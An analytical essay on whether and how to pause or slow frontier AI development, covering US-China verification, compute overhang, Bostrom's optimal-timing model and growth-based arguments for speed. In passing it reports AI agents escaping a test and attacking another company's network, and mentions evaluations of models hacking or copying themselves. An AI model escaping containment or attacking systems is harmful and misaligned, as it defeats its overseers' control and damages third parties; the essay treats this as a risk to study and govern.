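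The hotline could prevent an unwanted war without slowing anyone down. If American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese network, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Beijing would need to learn quickly that the attack was an accident and have a reason to believe it.

When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a person involved, according to Bessent. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. Both governments give up little by making it, since neither is likely to want a machine to start a war. America had tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting, so the two countries can evidently cooperate in a limited way while remaining rivals.

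### What a verifiable agreement would need

An agreement to slow down would first need a limit that both sides could measure. American companies already disagree about how to measure a model's ability. The two governments might find it easier to limit the computing power used for training, although better methods let developers train more capable models with the same amount.

Inspectors would then have to find the chips, which is easier than finding germs in a vaccine factory. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and 100,000 of these chips together use well over 100 megawatts of electricity, about as much as a small city. Satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. Alexander reports that safety campaigners want chips to carry location tags, which would help enforce an agreement and make smuggling harder.

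Export controls make this task harder in one respect. American suppliers know roughly how many chips they sell and could put tags in them. If the controls push China to rely on chips it makes itself, outsiders will know less about how many it has. China would also have good reason to distrust a tag designed in America, so the two countries would probably have to design one together.

Checking what the chips are doing would be harder, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. Amodei's first step, placing permanent evaluators inside each company, is one way to find out. China would have to admit similar evaluators, and each government would suspect the other's evaluators of spying, so they might see only a few agreed measurements, such as how much computing power each training run used. An agreement also could not recall models like Kimi K3, which anyone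 can already download.

Finally, each side would have to discover cheating early enough to catch up. Senator McMahon raised this problem when he objected to the proposed pledge on the hydrogen bomb. By Alexander's conversion, a hidden AI programme with a tenth of a country's chips would run one or two years behind an open one using all of them. Inspectors could therefore miss some chips and still have time to act. They would have much less time if AI did most of the research at the hidden site, or if its staff found a far more efficient way to train models.

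## Compute overhang and the charge that a pause comes too early

Critics think compute overhang could make a pause in training larger models more dangerous than no pause, even if every country kept the agreement. Unused chips and better training methods would accumulate during the pause, and companies could use both to train their first model afterwards.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made the best-known case in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a 2023 essay that *Pause For Thought* discusses. Belrose reasoned that engineers make complicated machines safe by building them, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, researchers can correct faults while they are small and use the old model to help check the new one. Belrose thought that AI would progress gradually without interference, and that almost all the risk of losing control came from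 sudden jumps.

Belrose also argued that safety research needs current models. During a pause, researchers could study only models about as strong as GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, and Belrose thought they could already control those fairly well. Before 2020, researchers had no capable language models to study and worked mostly on theory. Belrose thought much of that theory was wrong and had misled the field for years. Daniel Filan, another participant in the debate, replied that some of it had pointed in roughly the right direction.

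### A two-year pause in numbers

A model's ability depends roughly on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Both have grown fast. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's total AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That growth may be slowing. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency a year.

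Suppose computing power and efficiency each triple every year. Together they grow ninefold a year, or threefold every six months. Suppose also that during a pause efficiency only doubles each year, because researchers have no large training runs to test their ideas on.

| Two-year pause | Growth in computing power | Growth in efficiency | First jump afterwards | Time steady progress would have taken | Delay that remains |
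|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production continues | 9× | 4× | 36× | 20 months | 4 months |
| Demand for chips falls, and only their price-performance improves | 1.7× | 4× | 7× | 11 months | 13 months |
| The pause also freezes the supply of AI chips | 1× | 4× | 4× | 8 months | 16 months |
| Chip production continues, but the law then allows only a threefold step every six months | 9× | 4× | 3× | 6 months | 18 months |

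If chip production continues, a two-year pause delays reaching 36 times the starting level of compute by only four months. Under steady progress, companies would first build models at 3, 9 and 27 times that level, and researchers could study each one. After a pause, companies could skip those intermediate models.

Whether that is a bad trade depends on how much researchers can learn before the 36-fold model arrives. They have 20 months with steadily improving models if there is no pause, and 24 months with the old models if there is one. The pause increases what they learn only if they learn more than five-sixths as much per month from the old models as they would from the newer ones. If the pause ends in gradual steps, they also get to study the intermediate models after the 24 months.

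A 36-fold jump is also the most that companies could manage. Training a huge model without first training a medium-sized one risks wasting an enormous amount of money, so most companies would probably train the medium-sized one first. But a company that feared its competitors might not spend long studying it.

### Whether the chips would pile up

Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every two and a half years. After a two-year pause, a dollar would then buy 1.7 times as much, while total computing power would have grown elevenfold at the rate Emberson found. Most of the hardware overhang from a short pause would therefore come from companies buying more chips rather than from better chips, so its size depends on whether they keep buying.

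wolajacy, who expects a pause to bring on an AI winter, thinks they wouldn't. Only Moore's law, the long-run improvement in chips, would then drive progress. That is close to the second row of the table, where the jump is much smaller. Opponents of a pause therefore shouldn't count both harms in full, because a pause that ruins investment in chips can't also leave companies with a huge stock of new ones.

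The evidence from 2026 suggests that companies would keep buying computing power during a training pause. Demand for running AI models appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026). *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* (Hsiao, 2026) describes companies that must pay for successive research cycles while also securing the infrastructure to serve their customers. A training pause would remove much of the research cost, but companies would still have strong reason to pay for that infrastructure.

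The new chips would then be in use answering customers' questions. To train a giant model after the pause, a company would have to take chips away from paying customers. If the share of chips available for training fell by half during the pause, the jump in the first row would fall from 36-fold to 18-fold.

### Making the jump smaller

Governments could restrict chips as well as training. Belrose thought this would be politically much harder, because people also use graphics chips for games and science. But a government could restrict only the most advanced AI chips and not those in gaming computers. The greater difficulty is the existing shortage of computing power, which a freeze would make worse.

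Ending the pause gradually produces the smallest jump in the table and the longest delay. It also leaves companies with about twelve times as much effective computing power as the law lets them use, which would give them a strong reason to cheat or lobby for a higher limit. The law could instead allow a threefold increase every four months, which would use up the surplus in a little over two years. Belrose doubted that politicians would follow such an orderly schedule, because pressure to lift the pause all at once would grow as rivals outside it caught up.

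There is little historical evidence that technologies make up for lost time in this way. Land speed records partly caught up after an interruption, and the American navy may have too between the world wars, but the navies of the other great powers did not. Herbert York thought a delayed hydrogen bomb programme would have made up some of the lost time but still finished later than the real one did.

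The 36-fold jump also leaves companies behind, because without the pause they would already have reached 81 times the starting level. The overhang closes quickly too. Once companies have put the extra chips to use, further growth again depends on new chips and methods, and AI stays about four months behind where it would have been. Governments would have had the two years of the pause to train inspectors and write laws, neither of which requires stronger models.

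A sudden jump could still do harm outside the laboratory. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, worries about overhangs that hit a society that has not adapted to the accumulated progress. A hospital is better placed to defend itself against hacking tools that improve slightly every six months than against three generations of improvement at once. Carlsmith nonetheless thinks the case for at least "building the brakes" is quite strong.

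### When AI does the research

Belrose compared a pause with gradual progress, but by late 2026 progress was speeding up because AI was helping to build its own successors.

Suppose AI doubles the speed at which researchers find better methods, so that efficiency grows ninefold a year instead of threefold. Without a pause, companies would then reach the 36-fold level in 13 months instead of 20, and researchers would have four months with each intermediate model instead of six. Faster research would already be eroding the gradual progress that a pause was supposed to disrupt.

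But a ban on large training runs would not stop existing models from doing research. If they doubled the speed of research during the pause as well, efficiency would grow fourfold a year instead of twofold, and the jump at the end would be 144-fold. A pause that also barred companies from using AI to improve AI would limit the jump to 36-fold and postpone that level by 11 months. Researchers would then learn more during the pause if a month with the old models taught them just over half as much as a month with the newer ones.

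Faster research therefore strengthens the case for a pause that covers research, and makes it riskier to pause only training. Irving allows for this in his proposal for a single company, which could stop small-scale work on new capabilities as well as large training runs. Governments would struggle to enforce such a rule on everyone because, as Carlsmith points out, algorithmic research is harder to monitor than chips. Such research can also be hard to tell apart from safety research, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

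The legal wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed in November targets this feedback. It would create little overhang, because even if companies trained nothing for 90 days, computing power would grow by only about a third at the rate assumed here.

### Too early in 2023

If safety research needs strong models, a pause can come too early to be of much use. This is why Amodei wants to slow down now but thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, cheating or hacking. He writes that studying them for such faults would have been like trying to learn human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria".

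Many people who wanted a pause had doubts about the most famous proposal of 2023, an open letter asking for six months. *Pause For Thought* reports that the organisers of the debate Belrose took part in could not find anyone to argue for a simple six-month pause, although many of the participants had signed the letter. Most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training runs anyway.

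I think the comparison with bacteria goes too far, because researchers could learn about some faults from the older models. They used models weaker than GPT-4 to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Companies still use this method, and Belrose cited it in 2023 as a sign of how well safety research was going. But nobody could have learned from GPT-4 how hundreds of capable agents would behave when they worked together, as OpenAI's did in the attack on Hugging Face.

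People could have looked for evidence on this at the time. Supporters of regulation were already proposing tests in which a model tries to hack a computer or spread copies of itself. If a model fails such tests completely, researchers can learn little from it about how to stop it. People could also have checked how well earlier safety research had held up. If most findings from the small models of 2020 had still held for GPT-4, then GPT-4 was probably worth studying too. Amodei's argument about 2023 rests on what the models could not do, and he makes it three years later, as the head of a company that would have had to stop. By September 2027, people can at least check his forecast of what a more capable swarm of agents could do.

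The advice to delay a pause until models are more informative can always justify further delay, because next year's models will always teach researchers more than this year's. Waiting for proof of danger gives the delay an end point, but it may come too late, because the proof could be a disaster. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that if governments demand too much evidence before they act, they will systematically neglect some risks. It recommends that early rules focus on producing evidence, for example by requiring companies to report what they find.

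Whether to wait before pausing depends on the chance of starting at the right time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a two-year pause lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if it starts at the best time, by 4 if it starts too early, and not at all if it starts too late. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the chance of starting at the best time is above 40%. An international pause would need public support, a way to track chips and probably several rounds of negotiation, so governments that wait for a clear signal could easily start a year or more too late.

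*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* rejects an absolute pause because nobody can time one precisely. A pause that starts too early stops work at a stage when safety efforts achieve little, and it prevents people from learning how close the danger is. If it also ends before the critical period, it may leave less time later. The essay instead recommends slowing progress with measures that governments can tighten or loosen as they learn more. A mild slowdown also creates less overhang than a full stop.

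Governments and companies could also write down in advance which test results should slow them down, who judges them, and what happens if they are unclear. Anthropic's 2023 policy had such thresholds, but the company judged its own tests, and some were inconclusive. A better rule would automatically slow the company down after an unclear result, perhaps to a threefold gain a year instead of ninefold, until an outside evaluator resolved it. The company would then have a reason to pay for better tests.

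### Hanson's doubts about enforcement

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2026 that a pause would be very hard to enforce because the number of countries, companies and other organisations that can afford to make, buy or rent powerful AI is rising fast. Governments have limited nuclear weapons to a few countries without needing a world government, but the materials for a bomb have stayed scarce, while the computing power needed for a given level of AI keeps falling.

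If a limit on computing power stays fixed and methods keep improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, someone with a tenth of the frontier's computing power could match the frontier from when the limit was set in a little over two years. Someone with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. To keep AI at the same level, governments would have to lower the limit by almost two-thirds every year, and the limit would eventually cover ordinary computers.

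That point is not close. For someone with a single chip to match a cluster of 100,000, the computing power needed would have to halve about 17 times, which would take 11 years at the current rate. One of Hanson's readers claimed it would take only months for research on a gaming computer to overtake today's frontier if regulation stopped the leading companies. Good models already run on one chip, but training a model takes far more computing power than running it. So Hanson's objection is strong against a pause meant to last for decades but much weaker against one of two or three years. If AI doubled the speed of research and outsiders could use it, however, the two years for someone with a tenth of the computing power would shrink to about one.

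Hanson also said that attempts to pause or slow a big change typically end up blocking it indefinitely. The record is mixed. Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months in 2011 and later abandoned nuclear power altogether, and temporary limits on nuclear tests above ground became a permanent treaty. But biologists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on combining DNA from different species, and the American government lifted its 2014 moratorium on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Grace compares people who fear that AI would never restart to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they never get warm again. A pause with a fixed end date, or with conditions that companies could realistically meet, would be less likely to become permanent than one that lasts until somebody proves AI safe.

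He also objects that researchers have little reason to expect dramatic gains in their ability to control AI soon, so a pause might end without any. A reader answered that nearly half the danger comes from hasty, careless mistakes, which companies could avoid by applying what they already know. That share is a guess, but the reply is sound, because a company can spend longer on its checks without a breakthrough.

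Hanson has reasons besides enforcement for opposing a pause. He thinks AI is unlikely to kill all humans soon, and he would highly value a successful AI civilisation even if it had no people in it. Someone who disagrees with him on either point has more reason to try a pause that might hold for only a few years.

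## Deaths caused by delay and Bostrom's calculation

Even a pause that worked perfectly could lead to deaths by delaying better medicine. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and advanced AI might save some of them if it arrived sooner. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighed these deaths against the risk that AI kills everyone.

Bostrom is best known for arguing that human extinction would be uniquely bad because of the enormous number of people who could live in the future. In 2003 he showed that if those people are counted, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. In the new paper he counts only people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient, but the disease will if left untreated, so the patient has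 to decide whether to have the operation now or wait for a better surgeon.

### The 97% figure

Bostrom assumes that people now alive would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. He assumes that with it, medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

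If launching superintelligence has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, average life expectancy after the launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The limit is so high because success would give people 1,400 years. If it gave them 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

### How long to wait

People can also launch later, when safety research has lowered the risk. Suppose the risk is 20% today and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But in Bostrom's model people have an average of 40 years left to live, so one in 40, or 2.5%, dies each year. An immediate launch would have saved 80% of them, so the year's wait also leads to the deaths of about 2% of people. The gain and the loss nearly balance, and the best delay is only eight months.

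In general, waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. The table gives the best delay for several starting points.

| Risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
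| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's paper prints 14.3 years where this table has 31, but his formula gives 31.)

Nobody needs to wait long if research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, and waiting achieves little if research is very slow, unless the risk is extreme. Even the best delay does not make the launch safe. If the risk is 50% today and research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, the best delay is more than nine years, and the launch would still have a 19% chance of killing everyone.

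The death rate in this model is too high for short delays. A rate of 2.5% would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. The real rate is about 0.75%, because most of the world's people are young and most deaths come in old age. Whether to wait another year depends only on how many people would die in that year. At the real rate, the loss from the first year of waiting is 0.6 points in the 20% example, not 2, and the best delay rises from eight months to about ten years, even allowing for people growing older in the meantime. Wars and other disasters would have to kill an extra 1.7% of humanity a year on average to raise the death rate to Bostrom's figure.

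### Discounting, better lives and diminishing value

Bostrom then adds three assumptions. The first is that people value a year of life 3% less for each year they have to wait for it. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 years today, and a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18. For a choice between launching now and never, the highest acceptable risk drops from 97% to 44%.

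The second is that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, which raises the limit to 72%. The third is that extra years matter less to someone who already has many. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom uses a curve on which 35 times as many years are only about 14 times as valuable. The curve comes from health research into how people value years of life, and nobody knows whether it holds for lives of many centuries.

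| Assumptions, each added to those above | 20% risk, 10% progress a year | 50% risk, 10% progress a year | 80% risk, 1% progress a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 3% discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 76 years |
| Life twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 27 years |
| Diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 32 years |
| Risk at launch with all of these | 18% | 21% | 58% |

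Bostrom says that such changes shift the best date but don't overturn the basic result that long waits make sense only if the risk is very high and progress is fairly slow. That is true of most of his cases. But the last column ranges from 14 to 76 years, and even with all three assumptions, the best choice in the model can be a launch that would probably kill everyone.

### Moving fast, then pausing

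In a more detailed model, safety research goes fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers can test the real system and use it in their work. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 16 weeks, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which cuts the risk to about 10%.

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is five years away and safety research removes 5% of the risk each year until then. If people could have AGI immediately, the best plan in his model would be to take it, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 10.5%. On the slower route, they would launch four and a half years later at a risk of 9.4%. In his model, the deaths during those years outweigh the reduction in risk of about one percentage point.

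The plan depends on the pause happening. If competition prevents it, the launch carries a 20% risk on the fast route and a 15.5% risk on the slow one. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading company is only a few months ahead, so without an agreement it could not pause for 1.3 years and stay in front. Companies in a race will also find it much easier to follow his advice to move fast than his advice to pause.

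Bostrom also considers tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. With such tests, people should launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. In one scenario the tests lengthen the average pause from 3.9 to 5 years, and in another they shorten it from 6.3 to 4.2 years. The tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

### How a pause can go wrong

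Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several are the familiar arguments about rivals, bad timing and compute overhang, and others are political. A pause that exempts national security could push AI work into the military, where outsiders see less of it. Enforcing a worldwide ban could require controls that lead towards totalitarianism. A pause could cause a recession, and people who expect to get poorer may fight harder over what is left. If governments ignore the calls for a pause and no disaster follows, they may not listen to the next warning.

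He also worries that a short pause could become permanent without anyone deciding to make it permanent. He compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. The people in charge usually won't be very old or very ill, so at any given time they may prefer to wait a little longer.

These risks depend on who pauses. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading company using its own lead to pause, as Anthropic did for six weeks, because such a pause needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last too long, and an international ban could last even longer, though a short, agreed halt to large training runs might avoid some of the danger.

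The list's warnings are useful for anyone designing a pause, but it gives no probabilities, and some entries exclude each other. For example, a ban strict enough to become permanent everywhere would not also drive the work to less scrupulous countries. Bostrom says a failed campaign might still do some good, such as by attracting money to safety research, and that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

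### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

In a footnote, Bostrom explains that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. One reader noticed that, by the simplest model's standard, a launch can therefore be worthwhile even if almost everyone would call it mass murder. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of people, chosen by lottery, and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. Average remaining life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, compared with 40 years without the launch.

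Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable, and that he built the later models to include some of what this one omits. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone has had an equal chance.

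These are fair replies to the 97% figure, but the reader pointed out that the later models have the same problem with smaller numbers. If a launch with a 21% risk of killing everyone is the best choice under those models, a launch certain to kill 21% of people would be about equally good. For anyone who cares about the future, the risk of killing everyone is worse, because the survivors of the second launch could still have children.

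### Present and future people

In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called it "deeply sociopathic" to risk everyone's future so that people now alive can avoid death. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

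Bostrom answered that he does not think this view is the whole of morality, but that it deserves some weight and he wants to work out what follows from it, as philosophers often do. He also thinks governments behave more as if they cared about present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka accepted that, but said that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out. He argued that practically any politician would call it a catastrophe if everybody became infertile but lived happily until they died.

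Even a little concern for future people changes the results. One reader proposed assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations. In the example with a 20% risk and 10% progress, they would then accept a delay of nearly eleven years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 6%.

Matthew Barnett, a founder of Mechanize, which sponsored Decker's post, thinks policies should usually benefit the billions of people who are alive now or soon will be. He thinks guesses about what happens in millions of years should not outweigh those people's interests. He also disputes the usual argument for putting future generations first. An asteroid that killed everyone would end civilisation, but AIs that killed everyone might build a civilisation of their own. If their lives had as much value as human ones, he argues, the future would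 not be lost, and extinction would be a disaster mainly for the people alive at the time. Those same people would be the ones to gain from faster medical progress.

That argument depends on whether AIs would have lives worth living, which nobody knows, and on whether wanting humanity to continue is mere prejudice. Barnett thinks it is, but many parents would disagree. His conclusion is also much more cautious than the 97% figure. He thinks people acting in their own interest have reason to speed up AI if they put the risk of extinction below about 15%, and to delay it if they put the risk above about 50%.

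### Consent and the 1,400 years

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being and mostly ignores their other preferences. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström imagines asking people what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He expects most of them to reject even 1%. He thinks companies should not build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and is shocked that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. Bostrom leaves future people for later work, which Häggström calls a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom say that the conclusions are not his own recommendations.

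That charge is partly fair. Bostrom states his assumptions clearly, but he also writes that surgery is the right comparison, without adding that this holds only if nobody else's interests count. When another reader complained that the comparison ignores the patient's wishes, he replied that the patient makes the final decision and that a calculation can help. That reply works for one patient, but here eight billion people share one operation, and those who would refuse it cannot opt out. A worldwide ban raises a similar problem, because it also binds dying people who would accept the risk. It would be better to settle this by a vote than to let one company decide.

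Other readers called the 1,400 years arbitrary. In the example with a 20% risk and 10% progress, even an unlimited lifespan would only shorten the best delay from eight months to five. But if success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the best delay would be almost eleven years. Bostrom also assumes that everybody would get the treatments, though poor countries often wait years for new medicines.

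Medicine might also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment for ageing would make a long delay much less harmful, and he models sharp falls in the death rate, but he does not estimate how likely they are. His model also excludes outcomes worse than death, so it leaves out part of the risk of hurrying. One reader feared, for example, that a few powerful people could use an obedient AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

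### Risk per year and risk per step

A separate argument for speed, which also counts future people, is that the world is already dangerous and faster progress would get humanity through the danger sooner. Whether this is true depends on what causes the danger.

Some risks, which philosophers call state risks, accumulate with time. Every year that countries keep nuclear missiles on alert brings another chance that a mistake, like the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, will start a war. Other risks, called transition risks, come with each new step, such as testing a new weapon or switching on a much stronger AI. Taking the same steps in half the time nearly halves the state risk and leaves the transition risk the same, unless hurrying makes people careless.

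Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year until it reaches a safe level of technology, and that getting there requires ten dangerous steps.

| Invented case | Risk from the years | Risk from the steps | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years, each step 2% | 39% | 18% | 51% |
| 50 years, each step 2% | 22% | 18% | 36% |
| 50 years, each step 5% | 22% | 40% | 53% |

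Going twice as fast lowers the total risk only if the risk of each step stays below about 4.4%. Stopping for good would avoid the steps, but the yearly risk would continue, and the chance of a catastrophe within 500 years would be 92%.

### The growth model

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner developed the argument for speed into a theory of economic growth. They gave two reasons why faster progress can make a catastrophe less likely overall, even if it raises the risk in the short run. First, society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. Second, richer societies will pay more for safety, because when people already have plenty, a little more consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. Pollution has often followed a similar path, which economists call a Kuznets curve, rising as a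 country industrialises and falling once it can afford to clean up.

Aschenbrenner's original 2020 version, also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, shows how much the chance of avoiding a catastrophe depends on the cost of safety. In its model, the yearly risk rises with consumption raised to a power *ε* and falls with safety spending raised to a power *β*. If the two powers are equal, doubling both consumption and safety spending leaves the risk unchanged. If *ε* is 1.5 and *β* is 1, doubling both raises the risk by 41%, and society needs 2.8 times as much safety spending to hold the risk steady when consumption doubles. It can keep this up for a long time by moving money from consumption to safety. But if *ε* is far larger than *β*, even very heavy spending may not prevent a catastrophe.

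This early model included only risk per year. In a forum discussion of it, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader imagined growth stopping for 1,000 years. The yearly risk in the model would stay the same, but the reader expected it to fall almost to zero because nobody would be inventing new dangers. A defender of the model accepted that this was a simplification, but thought that most of today's risk comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles.

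The latest version deals with both kinds of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. In a passage quoted in the business newsletter 2PM (*Strategy*, 2026), they add that doing dangerous experiments earlier does not change their total risk. However, if this risk rises faster than the rate of experimentation, hurrying increases it. The safest speed then has an upper limit, but it stays above zero as long as the world faces any risk per year.

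### When speed helps

The 2024 result applies to progress that speeds up equally everywhere. Racing to build superintelligence speeds up one of the most dangerous technologies, so the result applies only if protections against it improve just as fast. AI may help improve those protections by designing vaccines or finding software flaws before attackers do. But a company training its next model six months earlier does not by itself give governments better inspectors.

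The second reason for optimism also depends on someone spending the money on safety. In the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter named Carl objected that countries afraid of being conquered will pay for dangerous technology however rich they are. The richest country in the world was the first to build a hydrogen bomb, which supports his objection.

Companies can face the same pressure. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk of catastrophe on one side of a cutoff and lowers it on the other. Faster progress therefore doesn't always increase the danger in this model, and the number of competitors and the rules they face matter as well as the technology.

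Another difficulty is that the danger ahead may be much greater than today's. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* thought the argument for speed probably fails if today's risk is low and the arrival of AGI would bring a very high peak. Suppose staying at today's level carries a 0.1% risk each year, and getting past the peak carries a 30% risk in total. Staying at today's level for up to about 350 years would then be safer than going through the peak. But if people eventually go through it anyway, waiting lowers the total risk only if they use the time to make the peak less dangerous. After 100 years of waiting, the peak's risk would have to be below about 23% instead of 30%.

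The argument for speed also assumes that humanity can reach a safe period. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) examines what follows if it can't. If every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk would add one more. Getting through this century faster would then bring humanity no closer to safety.

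The growth argument is therefore much stronger against stopping forever than against stopping briefly. At a risk of 0.5% a year, a two-year pause adds about 1 percentage point to the total risk. Someone who counts only present people, and expects a successful AI to save them all, would add the 1.5% who die of ordinary causes during those two years. On these numbers, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 2.5 points.
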